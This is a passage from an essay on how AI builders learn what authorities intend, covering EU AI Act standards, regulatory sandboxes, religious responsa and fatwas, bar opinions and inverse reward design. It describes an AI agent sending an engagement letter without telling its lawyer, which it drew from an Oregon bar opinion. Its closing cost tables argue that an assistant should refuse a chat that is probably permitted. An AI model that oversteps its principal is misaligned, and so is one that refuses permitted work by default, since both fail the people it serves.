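A recognised European standards body writes a *harmonised standard* at the European Commission's request. Builders can follow the standard or demonstrate compliance in another way. If they follow it, and the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, they gain a *presumption of conformity*, which means regulators must treat the system as meeting the legal requirements that the standard covers. The Commission explains that public authorities then bear the burden of disproving conformity. An annex to each harmonised standard matches its clauses to the articles of the Act.

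In the office-assistant case, a firm that misread the rabbi was wrong. But a builder who follows a standard that misstates Article 14 has legal protection until an authority proves that the system falls short or the Commission withdraws the reference to the standard. Parliament and the member states can start the withdrawal process with a formal objection. Until then, the builder has little commercial reason to ask whether following the standard leads to the same verdicts a court would reach.

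When the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions, asked about the criteria for accepting a standard, the European Commission said that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. It also said that the requirements should concern the product rather than a company's competence or resources, and that the standard should avoid interpreting the law. Drafters can hardly avoid doing so, because deciding what counts as testing for automation bias is already an interpretation of Article 14.

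These criteria favour whatever an inspector can verify. An inspector can confirm in a minute that an override button works, but finding out whether tired recruiters ever press it requires studying them at work, and the result might differ between two customers using identical software.

### Missed deadlines and a later start

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that date, and Kroet (2025), in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, reported that they expected to finish in 2026. An updated request in June 2025 moved the deadline to August, which they also missed.

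In October 2025 the boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A draft that won enough support in its public enquiry could also skip the final vote, and JTC 21 would deal with the comments in the next edition. If the human oversight draft takes this route, a flaw reported in September 2026 could remain in the text that gives builders legal protection.

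The first standard to be finished covers *quality management*, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its systems compliant. The enquiry on the draft closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments. The draft failed both tests for approval, the number of national members in favour and their share weighted by population. JTC 21 set aside five days in March for disputed comments, and CEN and CENELEC approved the standard in June. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated on 21 October 2026, gives the standard's publication date as October and lists the other requested standards as still in development. The presumption of conformity also depends on the Official Journal reference, which was expected later in the year according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

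Legislators delayed the rules for high-risk systems in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 amendment to the Act, and gave the missing standards as one reason. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and only bought time.

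Companies designing hiring software in late 2026 cannot wait for the final text, so they are already choosing between possible readings of Article 14. Developers of the general-purpose models underlying that software have even less to work from, because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for those models. It refers them instead to a code of practice, and following the code does not create a presumption of conformity.

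### When builders help write the rules

*Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, by Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal (2017), describes regulation as a chain from a regulator, through an intermediary, to a target who has to obey. Regulators use intermediaries to get something they lack, such as expertise, staff, independence or legitimacy. The economic models in the previous section start from an intermediary's bias and calculate how much information gets through, while Abbott and colleagues ask what the regulator gains by tolerating that bias.

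The Commission gets expertise from JTC 21 but gives up some independence, because companies that must obey the Act also help to draft the standards. A builder with an engineer in the working group therefore acts partly as its own intermediary with the Commission.

An engineer who heard the argument over the word "override" knows what the group meant by it and can explain it to colleagues, so less is lost by accident in the last handover. But the engineer's company also gets a chance to make the requirement easier to meet. Companies outside the group get neither benefit. A small firm can buy the German edition of the draft, from €105.20, but it cannot read the minutes, which JTC 21 shares only with participants.

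Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the work. In January 2025 the group counted 143 members of JTC 21 and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. The Commission answered with the committee's own survey, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half. That survey had 146 responses from 195 eligible people, and ETUC cautions that the responses may not be representative.

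The two counts may differ mainly over consultants, who can describe themselves as independent while AI companies pay them. The campaigners wanted consultants to name their clients. Outsiders cannot easily resolve the discrepancy, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed an expert, and the code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's affiliations. However, StandICT.eu, a programme that supports European standards experts, publicly lists three of its fellows on the human oversight draft, two of them as convenors.

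A headcount is also a poor measure of who can afford to do the work. The EU pays about €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers in standards bodies, and €366,000 to ETUC. That money has to cover every subject on which they follow standards, while a large AI company can assign several people to one draft.

Another criticism is that CEN and CENELEC had little experience with fundamental rights, although much of the practical rule-making would fall to them. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius raised this early on in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021). Standards bodies are used to questions such as the temperature at which a heater becomes dangerous. But whether a hiring tool discriminates unlawfully can depend on how a court weighs the employer's reasons against the harm to applicants, which no laboratory test will settle. Some organisations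 with the relevant knowledge do take part, including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, and the children's rights group 5Rights.

The Commission replies that turning law into technical specifications takes people who understand the technology, and that companies are the main users of the result. It rejected the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to its own expert groups because they would exclude every provider of AI systems. It also relies on its own supervision. Seven of its officials are registered as non-voting observers in JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their scope and level of detail.

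The supervision has caught at least one serious change of meaning. Adopting ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, would have saved time, but the Commission ruled it unsuitable because it uses "risk" in a different sense from the Act. In management standards the word generally refers to risks to an organisation's own objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company could have followed the international standard faithfully without managing the risks the Act covers. The failed vote on quality management is also some evidence that the approval rules can stop a draft.

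The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content once the standard follows the proper procedure and fits the law. Much of what matters for human oversight is technical content, such as how quickly a person must be able to react. The need for expertise is a poor argument for secrecy, since publishing names and minutes would not remove any engineer from the working group. The Commission defended the secrecy mainly by citing copyright and the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which control the sale of standards. This did not satisfy the European Ombudsman, whose *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, called for a more open process.

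### Regulators that meet builders

The same Act also provides for direct contact. Each member state must have at least one *regulatory sandbox*, a programme in which builders develop and test a system under a regulator's supervision. The amendment postponed the deadline for opening them by a year, to August 2027. In a sandbox, the maker of the hiring tool could ask whether its alerts give recruiters enough time and get an answer about that tool. When the maker leaves, it receives a report that regulators must take into account in its favour, though the report is weaker than a presumption of conformity. A builder who follows the sandbox's guidance in good faith is also protected from fines.

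Spain ran an early pilot for 12 systems, in which regulators and participating companies worked together on the text of AESIA's guide to human oversight. Other builders can therefore benefit from those discussions, although they again receive only a document.

British finance has had sandboxes for longer. Its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, opened one in 2016, and its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) says that about a third of the firms in the first group significantly changed their business model before launch. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues) found that firms raised about 15% more capital after entering than comparable firms outside. The changes in business models suggest that contact with a regulator can change a product, but the extra funding may show only that investors trust firms a regulator has selected.

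The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers makers of medical devices, including those that use AI, a *pre-submission* meeting before they apply for approval. The company sends a description of the device and specific questions, and the agency normally replies in writing before they meet. The FDA generally stands by its advice as long as the device and the evidence have not changed. After the meeting, the company drafts the minutes and the FDA corrects them, which lets the agency check how the company understood it. Phone companies that received a list of numbers from the kosher phone committee had no comparable step.

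Some evidence that talking to a regulator saves time comes from drug development. The FDA compared new drugs approved between 2010 and 2012 and found that clinical development was more than three years shorter, on average, when the company had met the agency before starting trials. Better-organised companies may be more likely to ask for a meeting, so the meetings may explain only part of the difference. Neither this comparison nor the British studies checked whether companies understood the rules better after talking to the regulator.

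Sandboxes and pre-submission meetings also take a lot of officials' time for each product. The Spanish pilot included 12 systems, so most builders of high-risk AI in Europe will probably still depend on the standards JTC 21 writes.

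## Putting written questions to an authority that will not meet

Some authorities refuse all meetings with builders. Many of them will still answer a letter, and authorities in some religious traditions have done so for more than a thousand years. A builder who follows the right procedure can choose the case and get a ruling in the authority's own words, but the ruling covers only the system that the letter describes.

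### Letters to rabbis and muftis

*Responsa* are rabbis' written answers to questions of Jewish law. Jewish Virtual Library's *Responsa* describes how Jews from Spain to Yemen sent questions to the academies of Babylonia between about 750 and 1050. The academies' representatives, usually scholars themselves, collected the questions and sent them on by caravan with the communities' donations. In two months of each year, an academy discussed hundreds of questions before its assembled scholars. The head dictated each decision to a scribe, and the senior members signed it.

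A community could therefore get a signed ruling from an authority it never met. But the representatives also sifted the questions and corrected their language before the academy saw them. The committee in the office-assistant case might do the same to the firm's letter, which is another reason to ask for a copy of the question as the rabbi received it.

Some early responsa were only a word or two long. Later rabbis wrote much longer ones, and Washofsky points out that most responsa argue for their conclusions. The argument is often more useful to a builder than the verdict, because the builder may be able to apply it to cases that the letter did not mention.

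The academies also insisted that nobody send the same question to more than one of them. A builder should respect such a rule, but it does not forbid sending one question to the same rabbi through two different intermediaries to check them.

Muslims can ask a mufti, a scholar of Islamic law, for a fatwa. According to a passage from a book by Masud, Messick and Powers, reposted by IslamQA, muftis give non-binding opinions, usually after hearing only from the person who asks, whereas judges hear both sides, apply rules of evidence and give binding judgments.

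A fatwa may fit only the person who asked for it. Dar Al-Ifta's *The craft of Issuing Fatwas* gives the example of alcohol. A jurist states the general rule that drinking it is forbidden, while a mufti asks about the inquirer's circumstances and may permit it to someone who would otherwise die. A builder who found only the permission in a collection of fatwas could easily mistake it for the rule.

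Some authorities will not discuss hypothetical cases. Dar Al-Ifta recounts that Ammar ibn Yasir, a companion of the Prophet, once responded to a question by asking whether the matter had happened yet. It had not, so he declined to consider it. A builder with a working prototype and a customer waiting to use it is more likely to get an answer than one with only a proposal.

### One-word answers from the Vatican

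Catholics can send the Vatican a *dubium* (Latin for "doubt"), a formal question worded so that it can be answered "affirmative" or "negative". Bishops and cardinals send most of the widely known ones. In 2021 the Vatican's doctrinal office answered "negative" to a *dubium* on whether the Church has the power to bless same-sex unions, and attached an explanatory note.

A one-word reply is hard to garble, but its meaning depends on the exact wording of the question. In December 2023 the same office allowed priests to give short, informal blessings to same-sex couples. It maintained that this did not bless the union, while many critics saw a reversal. The 2021 question was about unions, so a builder who had turned the answer into a rule about couples would have gone beyond it and would have had to rewrite the rule.

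The authority may also dislike yes-or-no questions, and a builder who insists on them may get no reply. In July 2023 five cardinals sent Pope Francis five formal questions, called dubia, and he replied the next day with several pages of explanation. The cardinals reworded the questions to require a yes or no, and reported that he did not answer again.

### Regulators' letters

In the United States, a company can describe a plan to the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, and ask for a *no-action letter*. In it, the staff say they would not recommend enforcement if the company does what it described. In an *interpretive letter*, the staff explain how they read a rule. Under the SEC's instructions, which date from 1980, requests may not involve hypothetical situations or unnamed companies. Writers must keep to the situation at hand and give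 their own opinion of the law.

In an April 2019 letter, the staff replied favourably to TurnKey Jet, a charter flight company that wanted to sell digital tokens that customers would spend on flights. They listed the facts that mattered to them: the platform would be working before any tokens went on sale, each token would always cost one dollar, and customers could not move tokens out of the company's wallets. The staff added that different facts might lead them to a different conclusion.

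An engineer could turn that list into a specification with very little interpretation, and the list also shows which changes would require a new letter. The protection is limited, though, because the staff state in a no-action letter what they would recommend, which does not bind a court or prevent a customer from suing.

### Bar associations on AI

American bar associations publish opinions on what lawyers' professional rules require. In July 2024 the American Bar Association (ABA) issued Formal Opinion 512, on generative AI. It recommends that lawyers get a client's informed consent before putting the client's confidences into a generative AI tool. According to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, standard wording in an engagement letter is inadequate under the opinion. Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that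 ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding, and quotes the ABA committee's warning that the risks may change "in ways that would alter our conclusion".

As the technology changed, bar associations soon had to consider agents that act without a prompt for each step. The State Bar of California revised its 2023 guidance after the state's Supreme Court asked it in August 2025 to consider agents. A 2026 Alabama opinion on AI tools, including agents, holds that AI creates no new duties for lawyers and explains how existing ones apply, according to the National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its delegates approved on 31 October, include separate guidelines for systems with authority to act and for systems open to the public.

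The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) is the most useful of these for a builder because it answers a narrow question, whether lawyers may use chatbots to communicate with clients or potential clients. Its answer is "Yes, qualified". In its example, a lawyer gives an agent the goal of signing up a client. The agent might send an engagement letter without telling the lawyer, and the recipient could reasonably believe that the lawyer had taken the case, a belief that in Oregon creates a lawyer-client relationship.

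Several of the opinion's recommendations could be built as features almost as written. The chatbot should show disclaimers, a responsible lawyer should automatically be notified of each conversation, and a lawyer should approve anything the agent does on its own. Others still need interpretation, such as how soon a lawyer must review a midnight conversation to have done so "promptly." NWSidebar's *New Oregon State Bar Opinion on Using AI Agents for Client Intake* (2026) notes that the opinion applies the duty of supervision to the company that provides the chatbot, and does not treat the agent as the lawyer's assistant. The builder is therefore one of the parties the lawyer must supervise.

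A slightly different situation can need a new opinion. In December 2025, the New York City Bar Association issued an opinion on using AI to record and summarise conversations, which 2Civility discusses mainly in terms of trust between lawyers and clients. The association's *Formal Opinion 2026-2* (2026) then separately addressed conversations with non-clients.

A software firm usually cannot ask these questions itself. The Oregon State Bar's *Legal Ethics Guidance*, a policy on inquiries, offers the bar's members help with conduct they are planning. Members must explain the facts accurately and as completely as possible, and the bar's lawyers can ask for more facts. If the question is in writing, the reply can later count as evidence that the lawyer tried to follow the rules. The firm therefore needs a customer who is a lawyer to send the question, but it should write the technical description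 itself. It should leave out trade secrets, because the letters are public records.

| Procedure | Who usually asks | What comes back | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsum | A Jewish community or individual, often through a local rabbi | A ruling, usually with reasons | Others may reword the question on the way |
| Fatwa | A Muslim with a practical problem | An opinion on that person's situation | It may not apply to anyone else |
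| Dubium | A bishop or cardinal | Yes or no, often with a note | It depends on the exact wording |
| No-action letter | The company with the plan | The staff's view on enforcement | It does not bind courts |
| Bar ethics opinion | A lawyer | Guidance, often published | It is advisory, and builders need a lawyer to ask |

### Why US federal judges give no advice

Federal courts in the United States do not answer questions of this kind. In *Thomas Jefferson to John Jay*, a letter of July 1793, the secretary of state told the chief justice that the war in Europe was raising difficult questions about treaties and international law that often could not be brought to court. President Washington wanted to know whether the justices would advise him. The Supreme Court Historical Society says there were 29 questions.

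Jay, Wilson and their colleagues declined on 8 August. They wrote that the three branches of government were in some respects checks on each other and that they themselves were judges of a court of last resort. They added that the Constitution lets the president ask the heads of executive departments for opinions, and that this power seemed deliberately limited to those officials.

The justices called these only "strong arguments against the Propriety" of answering. According to the Historical Society's summary, they said the Constitution did not allow them to issue advisory opinions. The summary is firmer than the letter, much as the news brief was firmer than the Ger rabbis' letter, but courts have usually read the justices' letter the same way since.

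*Advisory Opinions and the Problem of Legal Authority* (Burset, 2021) shows that judges in England and British-ruled Bengal turned against advisory opinions in the same period as American judges, so the cause cannot have been purely American. Burset argues that lawyers had begun to disagree about how much weight precedents carry. Judges feared that readers would give their advice more authority than it deserved. They did not object to all advice, since Jay gave Washington legal advice in private letters and English judges went on answering questions from other courts.

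A rabbi or mufti could likewise worry that if he writes three sentences about one office program, a software firm will advertise them as approval of AI. A builder who promises in the first letter not to publish the answer, or to publish it only in full, removes one reason not to reply.

Builders have a few substitutes for a judge's advice. A federal court can issue a *declaratory judgment*, which states the parties' rights before anyone has to pay damages, but only if the parties have a real dispute. A firm that has been threatened with a lawsuit may qualify, but uncertainty about the law is not enough. Some state supreme courts give advisory opinions, though generally to governors and legislatures. For most builders, the practical choices are to write to the agency that enforces the law or to infer the answer from the court's published decisions. A private lawyer's opinion can help, but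 the lawyer is standing in for the court, which may disagree.

### A fatwa answers the question as put

Muslim scholars have a maxim that the fatwa is in proportion to the question. If a firm tells a mufti that its assistant only drafts letters, and he permits it, his ruling does not cover an assistant that also chats. The mufti has made no mistake if the firm left that out. According to Virtual Mosque, the person asking must tell the mufti every fact that is likely to matter.

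Despite the maxim, a mufti is still expected to watch for deception. Dar Al-Ifta quotes the medieval jurist Ibn al-Qayyim as writing that an inexperienced mufti takes an inquirer's words at face value, while a discerning one looks for what they conceal. The later jurist Ibn Abidin complained of people who obtained a fatwa and used it against opponents who did not know its contents. A vendor that advertises a ruling without the question it answered puts its customers in much the same position.

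Suspicion protects an authority well against a dishonest description, but less well against an incomplete one. A mufti who has never heard that some assistants remember earlier conversations will not think to ask about memory. The builder is often the only person in the chain who knows the feature exists, so the builder has most of the responsibility for mentioning it.

Builders who know that their description was flattering cannot rely on the answer. Dar Al-Ifta cites the Prophet's advice to a companion named Wabisa to consult his own heart even after others had given him a favourable opinion.

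### The wigs from Tirupati

A senior rabbi gave opposite rulings on the same kind of wig after hearing two descriptions of it. Many married Orthodox women cover their hair with a wig, and some of the hair comes from a Hindu temple at Tirupati in southern India, where thousands of pilgrims a day have their hair cut. Jewish law forbids any benefit from an offering to an idol, so the ruling depended largely on whether the pilgrims were making such an offering when they had their hair cut.

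Fleisch recounts in *The Great Sheitel Kiddush Hashem* that the question reached Rabbi Elyashiv in about 1990. Elyashiv received an explanation from a Dr Mohan, a Hindu priest and professor of religion in New York, that the pilgrims had vowed to give their hair and that cutting it was only a way to obtain the gift. Elyashiv permitted the wigs, but stressed that his ruling rested on Mohan's account, that others disagreed, and that the matter should be investigated further.

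He had stated the condition clearly, but in Fleisch's account the matter did not come up again until 2004. The Independent reported that Elyashiv then telephoned Rabbi Aharon Dunner in London and asked him to go to India. Dunner interviewed barbers, donors and temple guides through a translator and took extensive notes, according to Religioscope's *Orthodox Judaism wigs made from the hair of Hindu women not kosher* (2004).

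In Fleisch's view, the most important observation was that girls who wanted to keep their hair could have just a few snippets cut. Since these girls were not humbling themselves by going bald and were giving the idol almost nothing, Fleisch concludes that the cutting itself must have been the act of worship. Elyashiv questioned Dunner closely, heard an American rabbi argue at length for leniency, and banned the temple's hair. Women then burned their wigs in public. The Forward's *Orthodox Wig Controversy Likely To Ebb, Rabbis Say* also attributes Elyashiv's change of mind to the new findings.

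Fleisch wrote to defend the ruling, but the procedure he describes had strengths. Dunner's party had nothing to gain from either answer. Other rabbis had already sent an Indian couple, who spent ten days on a long list of questions. Two of the rabbis who heard the couple's report reached similar conclusions.

The critics thought the facts were wrong. Sperber (2009), in *The Sheitel Memorandum*, argues that the mission's members lacked the languages and expertise to judge what they saw. Sperber, a professor of Talmud who once served as a rabbi in India, adds that the rabbis consulted neither scholars of Indian religion nor rabbis living there. This may be too harsh, since Fleisch says that Dunner spoke at length with Hindu priests in London before he left and took along an Indian Jew who knew some of the local dialects.

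Rabbi Menashe Klein, another eminent authority, ruled that the wigs were not prohibited. According to Sperber's summary, Klein reasoned that the cutting took place in a courtyard outside the temple and that the priests called it a way to become a better person, not a ritual. Klein also had legal arguments, including the size of the loss, which he thought might reach a billion dollars. A Hindu scholar interviewed by the Ohio newspaper The Vindicator for *Women fear wigs are not allowed under tenet* considered the rabbis' concern misguided.

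Some of the questions Dunner's party asked the pilgrims were leading. The party asked why, if the hair was a present, people queued for hours at the temple when they could cut it at home and send it. The pilgrims replied that the hair had to be cut somewhere holy. That answer is informative, but by wording the question this way, the party had already argued against one of the explanations. "Why do you have your hair cut here?" would have been a fairer test.

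Much of the dispute was over whose description counted. Fleisch concedes that the professors may have been right about Hindu teaching, but says the law depends on what the pilgrims intended. Klein relied on the priests. Fieldwork could not settle whose description to use, because that is a question of Jewish law. A builder can similarly describe an assistant by its documentation or by what people do with it. It is safest to give the authority both descriptions and ask which one matters.

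Reports of the 2004 ruling also differed enough that women following them would have thrown away different wigs. Fleisch says it covered hair from the temple. Israel National News reported a ban on every wig made with Indian hair, because any of them might contain hair from a ritual.

### Teaching rabbis the technology

Training the people who issue rulings is an alternative to sending emissaries. According to Amar, most topics in the Zomet Institute's 2026 course for rabbis concerned physical devices, such as electricity on the Sabbath, smart homes, sensors and hospital equipment. The course included AI and self-driving cars among the issues of the future.

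Some Hasidic rabbis are also studying technology. Haredim 10's *And He gave instruction in their hearts* (2026) reports that rabbis of the Karlin-Stolin group began a seminar series in Jerusalem at another institute, which specialises in technology and Jewish law. Rabbi Yosef Zvi Rimon, who chairs Zomet's board and taught on its course, told JNS in *New center to grapple with Torah and technology* that young technology companies ask him how to make their products suit religious users better.

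Neither course has published evidence that its students rule more accurately. Training should at least help rabbis notice what a description leaves out, but a course on AI goes out of date quickly. The teachers also decide which features to explain, so the institute becomes a kind of intermediary. The rabbis who warned against institutes that certify Sabbath elevators seem unlikely to send their students to an institute. A builder might still ask a graduate to read a question before sending it to a rabbi who has not taken a course.

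### Writing a question the rabbi can answer

The firm in the office-assistant case might first draft this question: "Our safe, filtered assistant helps people earn a living. May businesses use it if we prevent inappropriate conversation?" The rabbi would probably say yes, but the firm would learn nothing from his answer, because the draft praises the product and uses the word "inappropriate" without asking him to define it.

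A better letter describes something that happened:

> A bookkeeper licensed to use the program typed that it had been a long week. The program replied in two friendly sentences and asked her how the week had gone. She answered, and the exchange went on for ten minutes. The full text is attached. Is this permitted? If you are willing, please tell us the reason. We will apply your answer only to the program described here, and we will write again before it can speak aloud, remember earlier conversations or work outside the office.

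The letter raises only one issue, so that the reason for a "no" is clear. If it described a bookkeeper who had no licence and was chatting at midnight, the rabbi could be objecting to the lack of a licence, the hour or the chat. The letter also avoids words such as "companion" or "tool", which would suggest an answer. The firm can give its own view, as the SEC wants, but on a separate page, so that the rabbi can tell the facts from the argument.

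Few people can picture a chatbot's tone from a description, so the firm should attach printed samples of ordinary outputs, including some that embarrass it, and say how it chose them. A model can answer the same message differently each time, so a single sample shows what the program can do but not how often it does it. If 5 replies in 100 turn into small talk despite the filter, the firm should tell the rabbi. Whether he can tolerate that rate is a separate question. Some samples may contain material he would not want to read, so the firm can first ask the committee whether to enclose or describe them.

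Knowing the reason for a ruling helps the firm with cases it did not ask about. Suppose the rabbi forbids the chat because it has no natural end. Then an hour of exchanging recipes is probably forbidden too, but a payment reminder in a warm tone is fine. If he forbids it because a machine should not behave like a friend, the warm reminder may also be a problem. He might decline to give a reason, perhaps because he does not want engineers to apply it to new cases. The firm should then keep closely to the cases he decided.

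The firm should promise to write again only about changes that might alter the rabbi's answer, which is another reason to ask what his answer depends on. Developers update their models often, and reporting every update would soon exhaust his patience. If Elyashiv's 1990 ruling had come with a date for checking Mohan's account, the women might have found out much sooner.

Finally, the firm should file the question, the attachments and the answer together. The copyists who preserved the Babylonian academies' responsa split long replies among different booklets and often cut the opening lines. Scholars still struggle to tell who wrote many of the replies.

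### Which cases to send, and how many

An authority who answers letters may answer only a few, so each question should pose a case on which the candidate readings disagree. In the earlier example, the people interpreting the rabbi's sentence gave a 70% chance that it meant a list of banned topics, 20% that it meant a ban on open-ended conversation, and 10% that it meant a licensing rule. The value of a question can be measured in *bits*, where one bit is the information a yes or no answer provides when both are equally likely.

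| Question | Chance of a "no" | Information in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| May a licensed shopkeeper ask for the election date, a listed topic? | 70% | 0.88 bits |
| May a licensed bookkeeper chat about the week? | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| May an unlicensed apprentice have an email translated? | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| May a licensed bookkeeper have a payment reminder drafted? | 0% | 0 bits |

If the firm can ask only one question, it should ask about the election date, though this choice rests on guessed percentages. The payment reminder is also worth including if there is room. Every reading on the firm's list permits the reminder, so a "yes" would not help the firm choose between them, but a "no" would show that the rabbi meant something else.

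The number of questions needed grows slowly with the number of possible readings. Suppose the rabbi may have meant any combination of four restrictions: no listed topics, no open-ended conversation, no unlicensed users and no use outside working hours. That makes 16 readings, counting the one with no restrictions, and the firm considers them equally likely. A yes or no answer can at best halve the number that remain, so the firm needs at least four answers to get from 16 to one. Four cases that each test one restriction are enough.

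This assumes that the answers arrive intact. If a committee relays each one correctly 90% of the time, an answer carries

1 − H(0.1) = 0.53 bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

With a 10% error rate, each yes-or-no answer loses H(0.1) = 0.47 bits of information and conveys the remaining 0.53. Identifying one of 16 readings takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and 4 divided by 0.53 is 7.5, so the firm needs about eight answers.

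Eight answers are a minimum and do not guarantee success. With four relayed answers, the firm identifies the right reading 66% of the time. With the best possible set of eight, it would do so about 85% of the time. Asking about each restriction twice does not help, because the firm can only guess when the two answers differ. If the firm instead asks about three different cases for each restriction and goes with the majority, it needs 12 answers and identifies the right reading 89% of the time.

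Even those figures assume that errors are independent, but a committee that misunderstands "conversation" may get all three chat cases wrong. Instead of sending eight or twelve questions, the firm could ask the committee to let the rabbi mark his answers on the question sheet and send back a photocopy. If he marks it himself and understands the cases, four questions are enough again.

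## Inferring the values from texts, past rulings and second-hand instructions

When no more answers are coming, the builder has to work from the relayed instruction, the authority's published rulings and whatever else the community has written. The obvious approach is to treat the instruction as the goal and build exactly what it says. The builder can instead treat it as evidence of what the authority wants. The committee sent a list of banned topics because of something the rabbi wanted, and the builder tries to work out what that was.

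### A robot, a map and some lava

The best-known version of this idea comes from robotics. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who writes a *reward function*, a formula that scores a robot's possible routes. She wants the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She is thinking only of dirt and grass, so her formula leaves out lava. If the robot later encounters lava, it may drive through it by following the formula literally.

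A formula that penalised lava would have produced exactly the same routes on Alice's own maps as the one she wrote. So her choice is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava, and the robot should remain uncertain whether she does.

In the mathematical version, φ(ξ) lists the features of a route ξ, such as how many grass squares it crosses, and the weights w say how much each feature counts. Alice's true weights are w\*, the weights she wrote down are w̃, and the maps she had in mind are M̃. The probability that she writes w̃ is

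P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w\*ᵀφ̃)

Here φ̃ stands for the average features of the routes that the robot takes on her maps when it follows w̃, so w\*ᵀφ̃ measures how good those routes are by her true standards. The number β describes her skill. At zero she writes formulas at random, and at high values she nearly always writes one that works well on her maps. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each set of true weights:

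P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w\*) exp(β w\*ᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w\*)

P(w\*) is the robot's prior. Z̃(w\*) adds up the exponential term over every formula Alice could have written. Without this sum, a set of true weights would gain credit merely because all possible formulas score well under those weights. Computing Z̃ exactly would mean planning routes for every possible formula, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximated it.

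They then tested the method in simulation. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot sampled plausible true weights and took the route that did best under the worst of them. It entered lava less often than a literal robot, even when it had no lava detector and only raw sensor readings. Both robots did worse when the formula relied on a classifier that could label terrain only as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The robot using the method had a harder time inferring Alice's true weights because the terrain was already classified.

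Planning for the worst case makes a system avoid pleasant surprises too, such as an unexpected pot of gold. Worst-case planning also needs a reference point for scoring outcomes. If staying put always scores zero, an uncertain robot will tend to stay put. Similarly, a chat assistant that scores every refusal as zero would refuse almost anything new, even though some refusals do harm.

### When an intermediary wrote the instruction

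Alice may write a bad formula, but she knows what she wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), which extends the method, says explicitly that the designer knows the true reward implicitly. A committee knows only what it understood the rabbi to mean, and it may also have wishes of its own. The calculation therefore needs another step. Let v be what the rabbi wants, u the version the committee is working from, and m the message it sends:

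P(v | m) ∝ P(v) Σᵤ P(m | u) P(u | v)

Like Alice's likelihood, P(m | u) describes how a writer turns an aim into an instruction. The new term, P(u | v), covers both honest misunderstanding and any change the committee makes because it prefers a stricter or looser assistant. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left systematic bias in the designer to future work, so the builder has to estimate P(u | v) from what is known about the committee.

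The maps also change, and now correspond to the cases the committee had in mind when it wrote its list. If its members were worrying about news websites, the list may omit small talk for the same reason Alice's formula omitted lava. The builder can ask the committee which examples it discussed, even if nobody can reach the rabbi.

What the firm can infer from the list also depends on what else the committee could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret "some of the apples are red". Listeners conclude that not all of them are, because otherwise the speaker would have said so. But if the firm's own form has only one box, marked "banned topics", the committee will fill it with topics whatever the rabbi meant, and the firm will learn almost nothing from the list about which reading is right.

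A firm that pastes the list into its system instructions shouldn't count on the model to reason this way. According to *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), many language models still default to literal interpretations when meaning depends on context. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) adds that an intention must be put into text and then survive rewriting by the system, which is in effect one more handover.

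### What a list of topics says about small talk

In the office-assistant case, suppose the firm considers only two readings of "not for conversation", a ban on certain topics and a ban on open-ended conversation, and gives each a probability of 0.5. The committee then sends a list of topics. The firm thinks the committee would do this with probability 0.8 if the rabbi meant a topic ban. If he meant a conversation ban, the probability is 0.3, since the committee might have misunderstood him or found topics easier to write down. The probability of a conversation ban is now

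(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.27

A bookkeeper now wants to chat about her week, which isn't on the list. A literal system would allow it. Suppose wrongly allowing a chat does 10 units of harm and wrongly refusing one does 1. With a 0.27 probability that the chat is forbidden, allowing it has an expected harm of 0.27 × 10 = 2.7, and refusing it 0.73 × 1 = 0.73. The assistant should refuse, or the firm should ask, even though the chat is probably permitted.

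In general, if p is the probability that the authority forbids something, refusing is cheaper when

p > cost of wrongly refusing / (cost of wrongly refusing + cost of wrongly allowing)

With costs of 1 and 10, the threshold is 0.09. Other costs give other defaults:

| Cost of wrongly allowing | Cost of wrongly refusing | Expected cost of allowing | Expected cost of refusing | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
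| 10 | 1 | 2.73 | 0.73 | Refuse or ask |
| 3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.73 | Refuse, narrowly |
| 2 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | Allow |
| 10 | 20 | 2.73 | 14.55 | Allow |

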